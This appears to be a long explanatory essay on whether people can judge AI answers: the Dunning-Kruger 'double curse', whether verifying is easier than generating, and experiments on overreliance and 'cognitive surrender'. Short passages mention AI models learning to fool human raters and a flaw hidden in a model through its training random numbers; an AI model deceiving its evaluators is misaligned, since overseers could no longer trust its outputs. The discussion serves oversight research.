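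Both versions treat a test-taker as someone who starts with a belief about her ability and updates it according to how she thinks each question went. Her view of a single answer can be mistaken, and ε is the probability that it is. If *p* is the chance that a person with the ability she credits herself with would get a question right, she believes that she got it right with probability

(1 − ε) × *p* + ε × (1 − *p*).

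Simulated low scorers overestimate themselves even when ε is zero, meaning they know exactly which of their answers were right. They expected to do reasonably well, and a ten-question test gives them too little evidence to abandon that expectation.

In the noise-plus-bias version, ε is the same for everyone. In the double-curse version, it falls as the score rises:

ε = ε₀ − α × (share of questions right).

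The first version predicts that estimated scores rise with true scores at a fairly steady rate. The second predicts a curve that is nearly flat among low scorers and steeper among high scorers. Earlier researchers had mostly averaged scores within each quarter of the participants, which gives only four points, too few to show the difference.

The curve did bend, and the double-curse version fitted both tests better. On a standard measure that penalises extra complexity, it was better by 29 points for grammar and 49 for logic, and a difference of 10 usually counts as very strong evidence. In the best fit for grammar, someone who gets every question wrong misjudges 45 percent of her answers, and someone with a perfect score misjudges 35 percent. For logic, the corresponding figures are 50 percent, which is no better than tossing a coin, and 35 percent.

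These fitted values also partly support the critics. Even the best test-takers are estimated to misjudge about a third of their answers, and the worst do only modestly worse. Letting ε vary reduced the squared error of the model's predictions by only about 1 percent for grammar and 1.6 percent for logic. The large samples provide good evidence that low scorers are worse at judging their answers, but most of what the model explains is a weakness that all test-takers share.

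Jansen and colleagues inferred ε from people's estimates of their total scores, without asking about individual answers, and few participants had the extreme scores where the two versions differ most. Inattentive participants could have flattened the low end of the curve by answering at random and entering a middling estimate. The researchers screened for this with questions about the instructions and a minimum time, and excluding participants who failed made little difference to the results.

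### Confidence in one answer at a time

McIntosh and colleagues supplied the missing measurement. In each of 90 trials, participants chose between two ways of completing a pattern of shapes and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. The researchers could therefore calculate metacognitive sensitivity directly, along with metacognitive efficiency, which adjusts for how much a person knows.

Poor performers were worse at separating their right answers from their wrong ones, with a correlation of 0.66 between performance and this sensitivity. Efficiency showed no reliable link with performance, so poor performers used what they knew as well as anyone else. They weren't overly confident either, since everyone gave similarly low confidence ratings to their wrong answers. Strong performers were much more confident when they were right. Weak performers were hardly more confident in their right answers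 than the strongest performers were in their wrong ones.

McIntosh and colleagues then estimated how much each factor contributed to the link between low skill and overestimated rank. Performance accounted for all of it, and differences in self-insight had a slight effect in the opposite direction. They conclude that their data refute the double curse as an explanation of the pattern. On raw scores, where participants guessed too low on average, the top performers misjudged themselves by more than the bottom performers did, as expected from the right-hand column of the table.

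Their conclusion about the cause is less secure than their measurements. Overestimation is the estimate minus the performance, so performance will inevitably dominate any analysis of it, as they point out. A defender of the double curse could reply that we need to explain why low scorers' estimates did not fall along with their scores. Low sensitivity combined with ordinary efficiency also fits the double curse. The efficiency result does, however, count against the stronger claim that unskilled people have a further defect of self-reflection.

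McIntosh and colleagues allow an exception for people who consistently follow a wrong rule and so give wrong answers with high confidence. Kruger and Dunning's card problems look like such a case, since the lowest scorers solved almost none but thought they had solved more than half. Coutinho, Thomas and colleagues (2024) found in *Unskilled and unaware* that the low performers whose estimates were further off were more confident in those estimates, which fits badly with the picture of low performers as humble.

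### Whom to warn about AI answers

None of these experiments involved AI, but the two accounts imply different warnings for people who use it. If the double curse causes the pattern, novices are the people to warn. If the critics are right, both good and poor performers misjudge themselves, and warning only novices misses most of the problem. In the first worked example, the lowest quarter account for slightly less than half of the total error. The top quarter's error matters too, because an accountant who underrates her own knowledge may defer to an AI assistant when she is right.

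Many novices may not need the warning. Gaze (2023), writing for Social Science Space, reports that in his own team's research nearly 80 percent of unskilled students estimated their ability fairly well, though the figure depends on how wide a margin counts as fair. The novices who do need the warning may not think it applies to them, like the person in the example who is at the 12th percentile but believes he is slightly above average.

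Warning everybody has a different drawback. If the warning lowers the average guess from 60 to 50, the lowest quarter's overestimate shrinks from 40 points to 30, but the top quarter's underestimate grows from 20 to 30. The 0.2 does not change, so people know no more than before about where they stand.

For someone reading an AI answer, though, the dispute over total scores and ranks matters less than whether she can tell a right answer from a wrong one. Evidence from both sides of the dispute, Jansen and colleagues' models and McIntosh and colleagues' confidence ratings, indicates that people who know less are worse at this. Noise plus bias also doesn't explain why Kruger and Dunning's low scorers were worse at grading other students' grammar tests, because those grades were not self-estimates. So novices may have particular trouble with AI answers even if the critics are right about the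 Dunning-Kruger pattern. If they react to those answers as the weakest puzzle-solvers did to their own, they will be unsure of nearly all of them, and their doubts will do little to help them choose which to check.

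## The case that checking can be easier than answering

Critics and defenders of the double curse have mostly studied people who judge an answer by how right it seems. For some questions, a person can test the answer instead. Someone factoring 8,633 by hand would divide it by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on through the prime numbers, and would first get a whole number at the 24th prime, 89. Checking the answer "89 × 97" takes one multiplication. A person who would have given up long before reaching 89 can do that on a calculator and be certain of the result.

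For a large class of tasks, people who take this view reject step 2 of the double curse, the claim that recognising errors takes the same knowledge as avoiding them. Several of them came to the question from AI safety research, wanting to know whether people could supervise machines that are better at a task than they are.

### Answers that come with a certificate

The gap in difficulty between finding an answer and checking it grows with larger numbers. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, imagines multiplying two 1,000-digit primes and asking someone to recover them from the product. Checking a proposed answer takes a split second, but finding one is practically impossible, and internet security depends on this difference. Cook concludes that an unreliable AI is acceptable for problems where checking is far easier than solving.

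In computer science, a certificate is information that comes with an answer and allows it to be checked. For example, the answer to whether 8,633 has a factor between 2 and 90 is yes, and the certificate is 89. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check quickly, meaning in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Most computer scientists believe that some NP problems cannot be solved that quickly, though nobody has proved it.

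Certificates change what a novice can get out of an assistant. Li and Steyvers showed that someone who is merely guessing can do no better than the assistant if her only choice is between its answer and her own. If she can test each answer and ask again when it fails, she can do much better. Suppose the assistant is right with probability *p* on each attempt, and she accepts every right answer but also lets through a share *m* of the wrong ones. Then the answer she finally accepts is right with probability

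*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *m*).

If an assistant is right only a quarter of the time, a novice with a perfect check (*m* = 0) always ends up with a right answer, after four attempts on average. If she misses one wrong answer in ten, her final answer is right 77 percent of the time. This falls to 40 percent if she misses half of them, and to 25 percent if she misses them all. The formula assumes that attempts are independent, which is optimistic, since an assistant that has misunderstood a question may well misunderstand it again.

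### Less time or less knowledge

Jan Leike, then working at OpenAI on making AI systems do what people intend, argues in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that "evaluation is easier than generation" is a very general principle. He points out that any sport or game worth watching must have this property, because the audience has to be able to tell who is ahead. A viewer can often see who is winning at chess from the pieces left on the board, or at the strategy game StarCraft from each player's army and economy. Shoppers can compare smartphones they could never build. Companies judge employees in a small fraction of the time the employees spend working, and Leike thinks promotions and firings would be close to random if these judgments didn't work.

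His most detailed example is peer review at NeurIPS, a large AI conference. A paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours to write, and four reviewers together spend about 12 hours on it. In an experiment, separate committees reviewed the same papers and agreed 77 percent of the time on whether to accept them. But two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would already agree on about 62 percent of them (0.25² + 0.75² = 0.625), mostly by rejecting the same ones. Agreement also doesn't show that the decisions were right, since two committees can miss the same flaw.

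This example is of limited use for the double curse because the reviewers do research in the field themselves. The experiment shows that judging a paper takes less time than writing one, but not whether it takes less knowledge, which "easier" can also mean. In a contrasting example from Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them but requires only school arithmetic.

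Even the factoring example is mainly about time, since anyone who can multiply 89 by 97 could also find the factors by trying one number after another. A defender of the double curse could accept the example and still hold step 2, because the person in it already has the relevant knowledge.

Wei's example of a website is a better counterexample. Building something like Instagram takes years for a team of engineers who know about databases and networks, but any layperson can post a photo and quickly see whether the site works. Kruger and Dunning made an exception for coaches and art appraisers, who lack only the physical ability to perform. Programming is intellectual work, so Wei's example goes beyond their exceptions. His example is still limited, because a layperson can't tell from posting a photo whether the site keeps her password safe.

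Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, made the strongest version of the claim in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He was responding to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who doubted that people could verify an advanced AI's research proposals. Christiano wrote that in research and development, verification is "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". He says he states most of his disagreements without argument, and he supports this one only by appealing to practical experience. The people with that experience, like Leike's reviewers, are usually trained in the field.

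Leike allows for exceptions to the principle that checking is easier than answering. Writing your own signature is easier than telling whether a scribble is your signature. Without laboratory equipment, buyers of nutritional supplements cannot tell whether the pills contain what the label claims, so poor products flood the market. In a later talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, he said the important question is whether the principle fails for the tasks people care about. An audience member observed that digital signatures are easier to check than to produce, because only the holder of a secret key can produce one but anyone can verify it. How easy an answer is to check can therefore depend on the tools people have built for checking it as well as on the subject.

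### Wentworth's reply

John Wentworth, also an alignment researcher, objected in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that the intuition that verification is easier comes from a biased sample. People who have thought a lot about NP see that verification is easier there, but NP consists of problems whose solutions are easy to verify, so it doesn't show that verification is easier in general. He suspects that everyday experience has the same bias, because people prefer to delegate work that they can check. Christiano similarly concedes in his own essay that researchers in most fields choose problems for their tractability.

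Wentworth's counterexample is the halting problem. A program halts if it eventually finishes instead of running forever. Anyone who can program can write one that halts, for instance by having it print a word and stop. But no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it halts.

Several readers replied that this compares writing one easy program with checking every possible program. Someone who asks for a program that halts, and receives one she cannot assess, can ask for a simpler one. Others said that the writer should supply a proof with the program. Another example from the discussion shows how much this can help. Anyone can easily produce a number with exactly two prime factors by multiplying two large primes, but someone who sees only the product will find it very hard to confirm that it has exactly two. If the writer also supplies the two primes, most of the difficulty disappears.

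The right to send an answer back helps a novice only if she knows that she hasn't understood it. Wentworth replied to his critics that an adversary will look for cases that fool the person checking, who then won't ask for another try. Although ordinary AI assistants are not built to deceive their users, developers train them partly on people's ratings, which rewards answers that look right to the rater. Leike himself expects that models will eventually learn to fool human evaluators. He also accepts that answers designed to mislead may be much harder to evaluate, and that code is harder to judge if the reviewer isn't allowed to run it. In that situation, he suggests, rewriting the code could be easier than finding a hidden flaw.

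In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth writes that if he thoroughly researched any object in his house, he would usually find it bad in ways that he had not noticed but would have paid to avoid. He blames this on not knowing "what to pay attention to". The maker has no reason to fix a defect that no buyer looks for. He sees the same problem in outsourced programming. A customer who receives a large block of code cannot easily confirm that it does what she wants and has no security holes, and specifying what she wants precisely enough for a checking tool to use may be as much work as writing the code.

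There is little evidence for the household claim. Wentworth admits that testing it would be costly, and one reader reported the opposite, that looking into popular products mostly revealed good features he hadn't known about. A refrigerator can also have defects its owner never notices and still be far better than any she could make. So Wentworth's examples do little to weaken the claim that checking is easier than producing.

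Checking an answer can be easier than producing one and still be too hard for a novice. Evaluating a plan for heart surgery is surely easier than drawing one up, but almost no one who isn't a surgeon can do it.

### When a novice can check

Four conditions together make an answer checkable by someone who does not know the subject.

1. There is a public standard of success. The novice can find out what counts as right without being an expert, as with the rules of a puzzle.
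2. The path from the answer to that standard is short enough for her to follow in the time she has.
3. She can carry out each step herself, using ordinary skills such as reading, arithmetic or pressing a button.
4. Errors show. If the answer is wrong, at least one step fails in a way that she will notice.

Without the last condition, checking can do harm, because a wrong answer that has passed a test looks more reliable than one that nobody tested. A student might confirm that every book in an assistant's bibliography exists and then feel reassured about an essay that misreports them all.

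| Answer | Public standard? | Short path? | Steps within reach? | Do errors show? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed sudoku | Yes, each row, column and box has the digits 1 to 9 once | Yes, 27 groups of nine | Yes | Yes |
| Code with tests | As far as the tests express what the user wants | Yes | Yes, if she can run them | Only those the tests cover |
| Quotation with a source | Yes, the words are there or they aren't | Yes, if the source is open and searchable | Yes | Misquotation does, missing context may not |
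| Medical recommendation | Partly, since patients weigh risks differently | Seldom | Some, such as comparing a dose with the leaflet | Often late or never |
| Legal strategy | Partly, since a good strategy can lose | No | Some, such as looking up a deadline | Often only once the case is over |
| An essay's argument | Weak, because informed readers disagree | Varies | Some, such as spotting a contradiction | A contradiction may, a false premise may not |

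The sudoku meets all four conditions. Someone who has never completed one can learn the rules in a minute and check a finished grid, as long as she also checks that the starting digits are unchanged. Time does not necessarily help someone judge the medical recommendation or the legal strategy. A patient who feels better after a week cannot tell whether the treatment worked or she would have recovered anyway.

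Some entries depend on work that somebody has already done. Wei observes that such preparation can make a task easier to check. Reading code for mistakes is tedious, but anyone with a good set of tests can check a solution quickly, and a competition maths problem is trivial to mark with the answer key. Checking still depends on subject knowledge in these cases, but an expert has put that knowledge into the tests or the key, so a novice can use it without having it. It therefore matters who wrote them. If an assistant misreads a request and writes both the code and the tests, the code may pass tests based on the same misreading.

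Wei also describes tasks where checking takes longer than answering. Checking every factual statement in an essay can take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a new diet in a sentence ("Eat only bison and broccoli" is his example), but finding out whether it benefits people in general would take years. AI assistants make the first case more common because they produce essays in seconds. A reader may be quite capable of checking each fact, but checking forty would take her an afternoon, so she may settle for checking a few.

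Checking only a sample of the statements can be sensible. If 8 of the 40 are wrong and she checks 5 at random, she has about a 69 percent chance of finding at least one error. If only 1 is wrong, the chance is 12.5 percent. Sampling is therefore a fair way to find out that an essay is unreliable, but it will probably miss a single serious mistake.

### What an answer leaves out

All these checks start from something the answer contains, so they can miss what it leaves out. Suppose the woman with a question about her grandmother's heart medication asks which other drugs her grandmother must avoid. The assistant names five, and she looks up each one and finds that all five are correct. If the full list has eight, her grandmother may still take one of the other three. Checking item by item measures the share of the assistant's items that are right, which is 5/5, but not the share of the right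 items that the assistant gave, which is 5/8.

To confirm that nothing is missing, she would have to check all the drugs that the answer does not mention. The difference resembles one in the theory of NP, where a "yes" answer has a short proof but a "no" answer may not. A completed sudoku proves that the puzzle has a solution, but there may be no comparably short proof that a puzzle has none.

People are poor at sensing their own omissions. In Caputo and Dunning's word-search experiment, players greatly underestimated how much they had missed. *You can't be blamed for the unknown unknowns* (Jarrett, 2005) summarises the series of experiments it belonged to. Hundreds of students did several kinds of search, including looking for an artist's name hidden in his paintings and for grammatical errors in a passage. They rated their performance first from what they had found, and again after learning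 what they had missed. The later ratings were far more accurate.

The grammar task shows a second difficulty in reviewing an AI answer. The students were checking someone else's text, and they overlooked mistakes that were on the page. A reader can therefore miss gaps in her own check as well as gaps in the answer. Leike describes a technical example of a gap in the check. Someone can hide a flaw in an AI model by controlling only the random numbers used to train it, and a reviewer who doesn't know this would inspect the training code without checking where the random numbers come from.

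The improved second ratings, however, suggest that people can take an omission into account once somebody points it out. Readers of Wentworth's post similarly argued that security holes in software are very hard to find but usually easy to confirm when someone has said where they are. The heart patient's granddaughter could not have named the sixth drug, but if a pharmacist mentions it, she can find the warning in the leaflet. Leike reports that criticisms written by an AI model helped people find 50 percent more flaws than they found unaided, although the task was not hard for humans to begin with.

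This is not a check for completeness. One reader in the same discussion noted that someone can fix every problem an AI points out and still have no reason to believe it when it reports no problems. Finding an omission proves that an answer is incomplete, but finding none is very little evidence that it is complete, unless the people looking would probably have found an omission if there were one.

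Omissions are easy to see when the task itself fixes how much a full answer contains. A sudoku has 81 squares, so a missing digit leaves a gap. Multiplying 89 by 97 gives 8,633, which confirms that both are factors. Since both are prime, and every whole number above 1 breaks down into primes in only one way, the multiplication also proves that there are no other prime factors. For other tasks, the novice needs a complete list from elsewhere, such as the leaflet that comes with a medicine, and has to know that the list exists.

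For many questions, nobody can list all the possible solutions. Caputo and Dunning argued that this is the case for tasks like designing an important building or writing a country song, so people never fully know how well they have done. The same goes for legal strategy. A client can confirm that the cases her AI assistant cites are real and that its deadlines are correct, but she has no way to see a better strategy that it failed to suggest. A lawyer might see one, but even he could not be sure that there were no others.

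The objection from omissions is serious, but it applies to people with training as well as to novices, as Caputo and Dunning's graduate students showed. Subject knowledge helps because it gives readers their own list of what an answer should include. A cardiologist notices that an answer never mentions kidney function because she always asks about it.

### Which tasks fit which view

Kruger and Dunning wrote that the knowledge needed "to produce correct judgment" is also the knowledge needed "to recognize correct judgment". Their wording is narrower than the claim that answering and checking are equally hard, because it covers only judgments. A factorisation or a working website is not a judgment, and it can be tested without relying on the tester's opinion. But a decision that a sentence is grammatical comes with no proof, so the only way to check it is to judge the sentence again. Kruger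 and Dunning are probably close to right about tasks like this, and Leike's and Wei's examples don't contradict them.

Their claim stops applying roughly where an answer meets all four conditions, because a novice then doesn't need to know how to produce the answer to see whether it is wrong. The fewer conditions an answer meets, the more the novice has to rely on subject knowledge, and on what Nguyen calls a cognitive island there is nothing else to rely on. Neither side has measured how often people ask questions whose answers can be checked this way. Experiments are also needed to establish whether novices carry out the checks available to them, and how well.

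Wei predicts that the easier it is for developers to verify solutions to a task, the easier it will be to train AI to do it, because training rewards the solutions that pass. He calls this the verifier's law. If he is right, assistants will become most reliable on problems with definite, quickly testable answers, and more of their remaining mistakes will be in work such as strategy and argument, which novices are least able to check. What novices can check won't exactly match what developers can verify, because developers have answer keys that users never see, and users can sometimes check facts about their own situation that no developer could have known.

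## The case that users fail to monitor, whatever they know

People often skip checks they could easily make. Someone who spells well may still send an AI-written letter with a misspelt name because she did not read it through. On the monitoring view, users miss many wrong AI answers because they do not apply knowledge they already have. If so, experts are at risk as well as novices, and teaching people more about the subject will not by itself protect them. Users who fail in this way should have low metacognitive efficiency, which the double curse does not predict.

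### The demands of working with an assistant

*The Metacognitive Demands and Opportunities of Generative AI* (Tankelevitch, Scott and colleagues, 2023) compares using an AI system to managing a team. A manager has to know what she wants, divide it into tasks she can explain, judge the work that comes back, and decide what to delegate. To do this, she must monitor her own thinking and change her approach when it goes badly, which psychologists call control. For example, a reader is monitoring when she notices that she has not understood a page, and exercising control when she rereads it.

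Writing a prompt takes self-awareness. Someone writing to a senior colleague usually strikes the right tone without thinking, but has to describe that tone to an AI assistant. If the result is poor, the user must work out whether the instructions were unclear, the system is bad at the task, or it was bad luck, since the same prompt can produce different answers. The user then needs the flexibility to try something else. Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, whose work Tankelevitch and colleagues discuss, asked people without expertise to improve a chatbot by rewriting its instructions. The participants avoided effective wordings even after the interviewer showed them that these worked.

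To judge an AI's answer, users need well-calibrated confidence in their own ability to judge it. In an experiment with chess problems, people's reliance on an AI's advice depended on their confidence in themselves, not in the AI. AI answers make this confidence hard to get right. They are often long, and the psychologist Rakefet Ackerman found that the longer people worked on a problem, the less sure they needed to be to settle for an answer, even when they could say "I don't know". AI answers also arrive quickly, and people rate an answer as more likely to be correct when it appears sooner after the question. Tankelevitch and colleagues infer that a long text produced in seconds may raise readers' confidence both in the text and in their own ability to evaluate it.

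Users also have to decide when an assistant is worth using. Some experienced programmers turned off their coding assistant's automatic suggestions and asked for help only with repetitive work or when they were unsure how to proceed. Some less experienced programmers turned to it before trying the task themselves. In research on memory aids, people's confidence in their own ability influenced whether they used an aid, even after researchers controlled for their actual ability.

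Tankelevitch and colleagues organised other people's findings into a framework and ran no experiment of their own. They acknowledge that their point about speed and length rests on analogy with older research. They also say that novices may be particularly vulnerable, so the framework doesn't exclude the double curse, although one study they cite found no overreliance among people learning to program with AI. Psychologists still dispute whether metacognitive ability is general or tied to particular subjects. If it is tied to subjects, a person who knows no cardiology may also be bad at noticing when her thinking about cardiology has gone wrong, and a failure to monitor becomes hard to tell apart from the double curse.

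### How often people visibly check

Surveys and chat logs suggest that many users do little checking. Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed 319 knowledge workers, whose jobs mostly involve handling information. Those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking when they used it, and those with more confidence in themselves reported more. But people cannot report lapses they never noticed, such as copying a wrong figure without thinking. Those who trusted the AI may also have been giving it tasks that needed little scrutiny.

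For its *AI Fluency Index*, Anthropic (2026) examined logs of 9,830 conversations with its assistant, Claude, from one week in January, each with several exchanges. An AI classifier noted whether each of 11 careful habits appeared anywhere in a conversation. Users checked facts in 8.7 percent of the conversations, questioned Claude's reasoning in 15.8 percent, and pointed out that it might be missing context in 20.3 percent.

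All three habits were rarer when Claude produced something like a document or a program. Users gave Claude more detailed instructions at the start of those conversations, but they checked facts in 5.5 percent of them, compared with 9.2 percent of the others. Anthropic suggests that people may treat work that looks finished as if it were finished. It adds that users may have tested the programs outside the conversation, or that appearance may have mattered more than accuracy in these tasks.

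These percentages are shares of conversations, not of errors. Anthropic did not record whether Claude's answers were right, so a conversation without a check may have contained no errors to catch. The logs also don't include any checking that people did in their heads. An expert who sees at once that an answer is correct leaves the same record as a novice who accepts it blindly, so the logs are consistent with both the monitoring view and the double curse.

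*Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (Kobler, Clemson and colleagues, 2026) analysed 500 conversations between university students and AI tools in four courses. Students mainly used the tools to extract answers, even when their teachers had designed them for guided discussion. Where the tools were optional, 59 percent of the semester's use fell in a single exam week. How a course used a tool predicted these habits better than the students' preferences or the tool's design did. Students who ask for an answer may still check it, but they have little time to do so in exam week.

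### When checking is worth the effort

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke et al., 2022) treats checking as a choice. People weigh the effort of examining an answer against what they would gain from getting it right, usually without being aware that they are doing so. They rarely accept an automatic reply when writing an important email to their boss, because avoiding a bad reply is worth a minute's thought.

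A simple rule captures the idea. Let *q* be the chance that the AI's answer is wrong, *d* the chance that checking would catch the error and lead to the right answer, and *V* the value of being right instead of wrong. Checking is worthwhile when

cost of checking < *q* × *d* × *V*.

Vasconcelos and colleagues varied the effort required and the rewards in a series of maze experiments. Participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was wrong on about one maze in five. The researchers chose mazes partly because nobody needs special knowledge to solve them, so anyone could check a suggestion by tracing the path. They measured overreliance as the share of the AI's wrong suggestions that people accepted.

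Overreliance was higher on medium-sized mazes than on small ones, where tracing the path takes little effort. On some mazes the AI also highlighted its route, which ran through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong. This reduced overreliance on the largest mazes, but not on the medium ones, where the researchers had expected it to help too. A written list of directions ("left, up, right") contained the same information as the highlighting but took more work to follow, and people did no better with it than with no explanation. In another version, the highlighting turned blue after the route crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong suggestion, though with so few people the true rate may not be zero.

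The researchers then paid 114 people one cent for each correct maze in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. Overreliance was lower when the reward was higher. According to the rule, a participant who could check perfectly (*d* = 1) would gain 0.2 × 50 = 10 cents on average by checking a 50-cent maze, but 0.2 cents by checking a one-cent maze.

Checking is also worth less to people who know less about the subject. A novice who would catch one error in five gains a fifth as much from checking as an expert who would catch them all, so it can be sensible for him not to check. This may look like carelessness, but it results from his lack of knowledge. The rule also implies that people will check better assistants less. If the error rate falls from 20 percent to 1 percent, a check is worth a twentieth as much, and people will look less carefully for the errors that remain.

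### Puzzles with a right or wrong assistant

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested how people respond when an assistant is sometimes wrong about problems they could solve themselves. They ran three experiments and preregistered their predictions and planned analyses. The experiments had 1,372 participants in total, including those in a small online repeat of the first.

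Each participant answered seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the test's best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents. But then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20, so the ball must cost 5 cents. Participants with an assistant could open a chat beside each puzzle or ignore it. Hidden instructions made the assistant give the correct answer on some randomly chosen puzzles and the tempting wrong one on the others, always with a short justification.

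The table shows results from the first and third experiments. Accuracy is the share of all puzzles of each kind that people answered correctly, whether or not they opened the chat. The rate of following wrong advice is based only on the wrong-advice puzzles on which they opened it.

| Group | Correct, no assistant | Correct, assistant right | Correct, assistant wrong | Followed wrong advice after opening chat |
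|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 79.8% |
| Experiment 3, no pay or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 80.0% |
| Experiment 3, pay and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 57.7% |

About a third of the 359 participants in the first experiment had no assistant. On the puzzles where the assistant was set to be wrong, the others opened the chat 53 percent of the time and followed the advice in four-fifths of those cases, so they adopted its wrong answer on about 42 percent of all these puzzles (0.528 × 0.798).

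Some participants would have given the assistant's wrong answer unaided, because it was the one that tempts people anyway. A better measure of the harm is the difference in accuracy between the two groups. Accuracy was 45.8% in the group without an assistant and 31.5% in the group with one, a difference of 14.3 points, or about one puzzle in seven. If the assistant made no difference on puzzles where people left the chat closed, it lowered accuracy by about 27 points on those where they opened it.

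That fall is the best evidence for the monitoring view. Shaw and Nave assigned people to the groups at random, so those with the assistant were on average just as able to solve the puzzles as those without it. But they got puzzles wrong that they would have got right on their own, and lack of knowledge cannot explain these mistakes. The double curse is the claim that people need knowledge to catch errors. People could have that knowledge and still not use it, so the result does not refute the claim.

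Shaw and Nave call this behavior "cognitive surrender", which they define as adopting an AI's answer with little or no scrutiny. In Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), Nave contrasts it with using a calculator, where users still direct the work with their own reasoning. Shaw and Nave's measure is cruder than their definition because it counts every adoption of a wrong answer as surrender, even if the participant thought hard about the justification and found it convincing.

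Having the assistant also made people more confident. At the end of the first experiment, participants' confidence in their answers averaged 77.0 out of 100 with the assistant and 65.3 without it. People who had received more wrong answers from the assistant were not reliably less confident. In the third experiment, participants rated their confidence in each answer separately, averaging 82.2 on the puzzles with the assistant and 77.5 on the one without. Their confidence was about the same whether the assistant had been right or wrong. Still, an extra 10 points of confidence went with 22 percent higher odds of being correct.

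Time pressure did not make people rely more on the assistant. In the second experiment, 485 people could use the assistant on all but one of their puzzles, and about half of them had only 30 seconds per puzzle. Shaw and Nave counted an answer as wrong if time ran out. On the puzzle without the assistant, accuracy was 46.9 percent with unlimited time and 32.6 percent with the time limit. People with the limit did not open the chat more often, perhaps because typing a question also takes time. When they opened it, they followed 72.3 percent of the wrong advice, compared with 74.6 percent for those with unlimited time.

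Hurried people who used the chat at least twice solved 71.3 percent of the puzzles on which the assistant was right, far more than unhurried people solved without it. When the assistant was wrong, they solved only 12.1 percent. These participants had chosen to use the chat, so they may have differed from the rest in other ways.

The third experiment, with 450 people, tested whether pay and feedback would make them more careful. One group earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had got it right. They rejected 42.3 percent of the wrong advice they received after opening the chat, while the group without pay or feedback rejected 20.0 percent. They also followed right advice slightly more often (92.2 percent compared with 87.6 percent), so they had not merely become more suspicious of the assistant.

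### Using rewards to test the two views

Rewards help to separate the monitoring view from the double curse. A 20-cent reward for a right answer doesn't teach people arithmetic, so if they catch more errors when they are offered one, they must already have had the knowledge to catch them. By this test, many of the people who followed wrong advice in the third experiment knew enough to do better.

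However, Shaw and Nave combined pay with feedback, which may have taught participants something about the test. All seven puzzles contain the same kind of trap, so a participant who has twice been told that the obvious answer was wrong may learn to distrust obvious answers. The maze experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues better isolates the effect of pay. They gave feedback only in the practice rounds and then varied only the pay, so the lower overreliance at 50 cents must have come from greater effort.

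In the third experiment, pay and feedback also raised accuracy on the puzzle people answered without an assistant, from 42.4 to 64.2 percent, so people seem to have worked harder on everything, not just on checking AI advice. Wrong advice left the unpaid group 11.7 points below their unaided accuracy and the paid group 18.7 points below theirs. Each person answered only one puzzle unaided, so the difference between the two gaps is uncertain, but there is no sign that pay and feedback reduced the harm from wrong advice relative to unaided accuracy.

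Rewards can show that people had the knowledge, but people may also have it and still do no better when rewarded. Even with pay and feedback, participants followed 57.7 percent of the wrong advice. Some may have been unable to solve the puzzle. Others may have thought 20 cents too little to bother about, or felt too sure of the answer to look again. Such certainty could also explain why low scorers in the earlier research did not estimate their quiz scores any better when offered $100.

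Ability mattered even on these puzzles. Across the three experiments, people who received wrong advice after opening the chat followed it 73.2 percent of the time. They rejected it and answered correctly 19.7 percent of the time, and rejected it but answered wrongly the other 7.1 percent. People who scored one standard deviation higher on a short reasoning test had 63 percent lower odds of following wrong advice rather than correcting it. The double curse predicts this, because the puzzles themselves test reasoning. People whose trust in AI was one standard deviation higher had more than four times the odds of following wrong advice.

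Both sets of experiments used tasks that almost any adult knows enough to check. The puzzles need school arithmetic at most, and the mazes need only patience. Lack of subject knowledge was unlikely to cause errors in these tasks, so the results cannot show that it doesn't matter in medicine or law.

To find out, researchers could plant errors in answers about a specialised subject and pay novices and experts to find them, without feedback or other sources. Payment should help both groups if novices miss the errors because they don't examine the answers, but only the experts if novices lack the knowledge to spot them. A woman offered $100 for finding a mistake in an answer about her grandmother's heart medication would surely read it more carefully, but she wouldn't learn from reading alone that two of the drugs interact. Outside the experiment, the money might still help, because she could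 check the leaflet or ring a pharmacist.

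## Does AI help make people overestimate themselves more?

People overestimate themselves even without AI, so experiments can show whether AI help makes this worse only by comparing AI users with people who did the same task unaided. News coverage tends to answer yes, but it leaves this comparison out. Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* announced that people who used ChatGPT overestimated their performance across the board, and Live Science's *The more that people use AI* added that the most experienced users did so most. Both describe two experiments by Fernandes and colleagues, in which people with ChatGPT did think they had done much better than they had.

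### Law-school problems with and without ChatGPT

Fernandes and colleagues posted their results as a preprint in 2024 and published them in the journal *Computers in Human Behavior* in 2026. Participants solved 20 multiple-choice reasoning problems from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), which require no knowledge of law. Those with AI saw each problem beside a chat window running the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and could copy the problem into it with a button. They had to send at least one message before answering each problem. After each answer, participants rated their confidence on a slider from 0 to 100, and at the end they estimated how many of the 20 they had got right.

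All 246 people in Study 1 had the assistant. On average, they got 12.98 problems right and thought they had gotten 16.50. GPT-4o alone averaged 13.65 over 100 runs, so they would have done slightly better by accepting its answer every time. Because Study 1 had no unaided group, Fernandes and colleagues compared its participants with Jansen and colleagues' 3,543 online test-takers, who averaged 9.45 on the same problems. This comparison is good enough to show that AI raised scores, but it is weaker for self-estimates because different researchers recruited those test-takers earlier and asked them a slightly different question.

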